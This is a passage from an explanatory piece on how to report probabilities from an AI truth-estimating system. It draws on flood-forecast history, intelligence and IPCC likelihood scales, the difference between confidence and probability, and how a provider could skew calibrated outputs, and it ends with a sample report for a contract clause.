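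The way the forecasters updated the number made things worse. They repeated 49 feet for more than six weeks, even after a blizzard in early April, and the review concluded that repetition made the figure seem more certain. They then raised the forecast from 50 to 54 feet in small steps over four days. Crews kept preparing to add "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to move resources to critical buildings. A truth-estimating system that returns 99% every morning from the same data could likewise make people more certain without giving them any new evidence.

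The review recommended that forecasters look into giving the probability that the river would exceed a stated level. By 2009 they were doing so, which made the stated level hard to mistake for a maximum. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009), for example, reports an outlook that gave the river a 50% chance of reaching 38.6 feet in Fargo.

### Seven ways to report a probability

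A truth-estimating system's developer faces a similar choice of format.

| Format | Error it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number, "99%" | Vagueness: each user can compare it with their own threshold | Readers may take it at face value |
| Number with record, "99%; 91% of such statements were true" | Overconfidence | Needs checked cases similar to the new one |
| Range, "88% to 93%" | False precision | Readers may use only one end |
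| Word, "likely" | False precision | Readers disagree about its meaning |
| Cap, "above 99%" | Extreme claims that no test supports | Rules out actions with higher thresholds |
| Recommended action, "do not sign" | Mistakes in applying a threshold | Wrong for users with other payoffs |
| Abstention with a reason, "no tested cases" | Numbers with no basis | Someone still has to decide |

Asking users what they want doesn't settle how to report probabilities. When the Weather Service's reviewers interviewed people along the Red River, some wanted a single best estimate, some a range and some a full set of probabilities. Some would accept only a narrow range, such as 2 feet, which would have been far too narrow at Grand Forks. Others said they would use only the highest value.

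In 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company, deciding each night whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty for ice. People who saw uncertainty estimates with the temperature forecast made better decisions than those who saw the temperature alone, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but people who got both the advice and the uncertainty estimates decided best. This is a good reason to show the probability next to any recommended action. Users whose payoffs differ from those assumed in the recommendation can then see that it doesn't apply to them.

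Users can work out how much to correct a probability from a record of past results, but not from a general warning about overconfidence. We shouldn't expect the record to correct their decisions fully, though, since the people predicting share prices responded only weakly to their AI's stated accuracy. It is safer to report the corrected probability first, followed by the original and the record behind the correction.

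A range has to come with an explanation of what it covers, because "88% to 93%" could be a 95% confidence interval for the share of similar statements that are true, or the answers of two different models. The loss of trust that developers sometimes fear from admitting uncertainty seems to be small. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people in total, in which stating the uncertainty of a figure reduced trust only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers.

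A cap limits how extreme a reported probability can be but doesn't recalibrate the probabilities below it. Suppose the example system with doubled log-odds never reports more than 97%. Its 99.9% then becomes 97%, which is correct. Its 99% also becomes 97%, but those statements are true only 91% of the time. The cap gives both groups of statements the same probability, so readers can't tell them apart. A cap is most useful after recalibration, for probabilities more extreme than the test data can support. By the 3/n rule, 300 checked cases without a failure support a claim of 99% but not one of 99.9%. The report should then say "above 99%", so that readers know the number is a limit.

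When the system abstains, it should give the reason, because the reason affects what the user should do next. The user can ask an expert if the system has no record on the subject, or collect the evidence if it is missing, but neither response is appropriate if the system is withholding the answer because releasing it could cause harm. Readers who aren't given a reason may invent one, as the clinicians treating respiratory failure may have done. The system should still report a probability near 50%, since that can be enough for a user who would act at anything above 20%.

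### What readers understand by "likely"

Reporting a probability in words can hide disagreement that a number would reveal. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, so someone who needed a probability of at least 50% to act would have acted on some of those answers but not others.

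American intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). It gives analysts seven terms with fixed percentages and a second set of synonyms, such as "probable", and strongly encourages them not to mix the two sets. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

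| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

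An intelligence analyst would call a statement with a probability of 85% "very likely", but a climate scientist would call it only "likely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so its "likely" covers any probability from 66% up.

Even a well-defined word can be too coarse for a decision. Suppose a user gains 1 unit by acting on a true statement and loses 9 by acting on a false one, so that acting has a positive expected payoff only if the statement's probability is above a threshold of 90%. If an analyst reports that the statement is "very likely", which ICD 203 defines as 80–95%, the expected payoff of acting could be anywhere from −1 unit to +0.5. The scale also stops at 99%, so analysts can't use it to report a probability high enough for an action with a threshold of 99.9%, though for most questions about foreign governments they couldn't support a probability above 99%.

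Readers don't necessarily use the official definitions of probability terms. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticises an IPCC summary for using such terms without numbers, because research shows that readers translate them into a wide range of percentages. In a study reported in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to read sentences from IPCC reports and give the probability they thought each sentence expressed. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the term, the answers moved closer to the official scale.

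Readers who take every probability word to mean something closer to 50% than intended would partly correct for an overconfident system by accident, but they would misread a calibrated one. A truth-estimating system already produces a number, so the developer has little reason to replace it with a word. If the developer wants a word for readers who skim, the number should appear beside it.

Intelligence agencies have tried using numbers too. A CIA article describes a January 1976 experiment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages in two of its main product lines, a trial it later ended. Some analysts find even the official scale's seven terms too many. A former analyst argues in The Cipher Brief that colleagues seldom use the scale and that a customer often only needs to know that something is likely. That may be enough for a customer who wants to stay informed, but someone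 who will act only at 90% or above needs to know whether the probability is that high.

### Confidence is separate from probability

Suppose a system gives a 50% probability both to a fair coin landing heads on its next toss and to a new, unstudied compound blocking a certain enzyme. The first estimate rests on a great deal of knowledge about coins, and the second on almost no knowledge about the compound. Confidence in an estimate describes how good its basis is, and therefore how much new evidence could change it.

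The difference doesn't matter for a single bet that someone has to make now, because both statements offer the same average payoff. It matters if the user can wait. Suppose acting on a true statement gains 1 unit and acting on a false one loses 4. The user should then act only on statements with a probability above 80%, which rules out both for now. A study of the compound costs 0.1 units and is equally likely to move the probability to 90% or to 10%. At 90%, acting earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 units on average, and at 10% the user does nothing. The study is therefore worth 0.25 units before its cost and 0.15 after it. The user can't gain this way from the coin, because no ordinary study would show how it will land.

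The difference also matters when many decisions depend on the same statement. A company that bets on 100 separate coin tosses will win about half of them, but 100 projects that all need the compound to work will succeed or fail together, like the hospitals that shared one diagnostic system.

ICD 203 and the IPCC both separate likelihood from confidence. Under ICD 203, likelihood refers to an event, while confidence refers to the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* bases confidence on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. It expresses confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", and uses likelihood only for uncertainty that its authors can quantify.

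In practice, people find it hard to keep likelihood and confidence separate. The National Intelligence University (2024) describes years of disagreement among American agencies about what a confidence level means and which criteria should determine it. It notes that analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default, and it considers replacing confidence levels. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, cites criticism that IPCC authors applied the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the two scales remain unclear.

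The two quantities are not fully independent, which is part of the difficulty. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but has low confidence in that judgement. It calls this nonsensical, because a rational forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing new evidence. If the evidence could only raise 99% to 100% or lower it to 50%, the chance of the fall can be at most 2%, since 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 50% = 99%. An analyst who thinks a fall to 50% is quite possible should therefore give a probability below 99%.

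A report can sensibly combine an AI system's probability with a separate statement of confidence in it, because the two may come from different sources. For example, an analyst might write "The system returned 99%, but nobody has tested it on this subject" to warn readers not to adopt 99% as their own probability.

### Providers with a stake in the decision

Whoever reports a probability may want the reader to act on it. For example, a company that sells credit assessments might earn a fee each time a bank approves a loan. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) analyses how such a provider would choose the probabilities it reports if its expected calibration error (ECE) had to stay within a set tolerance. The model assumes that the provider knows the true probability in each case, and that the user sees only the reported number and trusts it.

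In one of their examples, half of the cases have a true probability of 30% and the other half 90%. A provider that reports these numbers is perfectly calibrated, but so is one that reports 60% every time. Suppose the user gains 1 unit by acting on a true statement and loses 2 by acting on a false one, so the threshold for acting is just under 67%. Suppose also that the provider earns a fee whenever the user acts. The table shows three strategies for 100 statements.

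| What the provider reports | ECE | AUROC | Statements acted on | User's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or 90%, as it believes | 0 | 0.81 | 50 | +35 |
| 67% for the 50 strong statements and 31 weak ones, 30% for the rest | 0 | 0.62 | 81 | +1 |
| 67% for all of them | 0.07 | 0.50 | 100 | −20 |

The second provider removes nearly all of the user's benefit without any calibration error, only by mixing weak statements with strong ones until the group is just above the threshold. It rates 81 statements at 67%, and about 54 of them, or 67%, are true. With a tolerance of 0.07, the third provider can persuade the user to act on every statement, and the user would do better without the system.

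Feng and Tang prove that when a provider's benefit depends only on the number it reports, its best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and stay calibrated in between. They point out that neural networks often show a similar pattern. A buyer who sees this pattern in a calibration plot therefore can't tell whether the provider deliberately distorted its numbers or has an overconfident model.

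A stricter tolerance doesn't always help the user. Feng and Tang construct a case in which the user does better when the provider is allowed some calibration error than when it must be perfectly calibrated. They also warn that if the tolerance is too large, users may stop trusting the probabilities, and the paper's results would then no longer apply.

A provider doesn't need to know the true probabilities to do this. Tang and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns a persuasive strategy from past data while keeping the predictions decision-calibrated. Their examples are benign, such as a government whose forecasts encourage farmers to grow a wider variety of crops. Users of these predictions have almost no swap regret, but swap regret only measures how much better they could have done by responding differently to the same predictions. The user in the second row of the table has no swap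 regret either, and still earns 34 units less than with an honest provider.

Buyers can reduce the danger by paying the same fee whether or not they act. They can also ask for the system's unprocessed estimates and have them tested by someone with no stake in the decision. The test should cover discrimination and net benefit as well as calibration, because the second provider is perfectly calibrated and its poor discrimination is the only sign of manipulation. An AUROC of 0.62 doesn't prove manipulation, though, since some questions are hard. The buyer needs the unprocessed estimates to see that an AUROC of 0.81 was possible.

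### A report for one statement

The following invented report combines a corrected probability with the evidence for it. A company wants to know whether it can cancel a supply contract without paying a fee. The system doubles the log-odds, as the example system does, and returns 99%.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Statement | "Clause 14 allows the buyer to cancel this contract without a fee." |
| Probability | 91% after correction (the system's original output was 99%) |
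| Record | Of 400 similar statements that the system rated at about 99%, 364 were true |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for the share that are true: 88% to 93% |
| Tested domain | English-language supply contracts under English law, one statement per contract |
| Not tested | Contracts under other laws, or with later amendments |
| Basis | The text of the contract only; the system has not seen the parties' emails |
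| Test | An independent law firm checked the answers in October 2026, using the current version of the system |
| Thresholds it supports | Up to 88%: a mistake costs at most 7 times what a correct action gains |
| Thresholds it doesn't support | Above 93%: a mistake costs 15 times the gain or more |
| Between these thresholds | Get a lawyer's opinion or more test cases |

The thresholds are based on average payoffs. A company that also limits the chance of a severe loss would use the lower end of the interval, where up to 12% of such statements could be false.

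If wrongly cancelling costs the company 4 times as much as rightly cancelling gains, it can act on the 91% probability, with an expected gain of 0.91 − 0.09 × 4 = 0.55 units. If it costs 19 times as much, cancelling is worthwhile only above 95%, so the company should ask a lawyer first. In that second case, a company given only the original 99% would have expected to gain 0.80 units by cancelling, but would have lost 0.80 on average.
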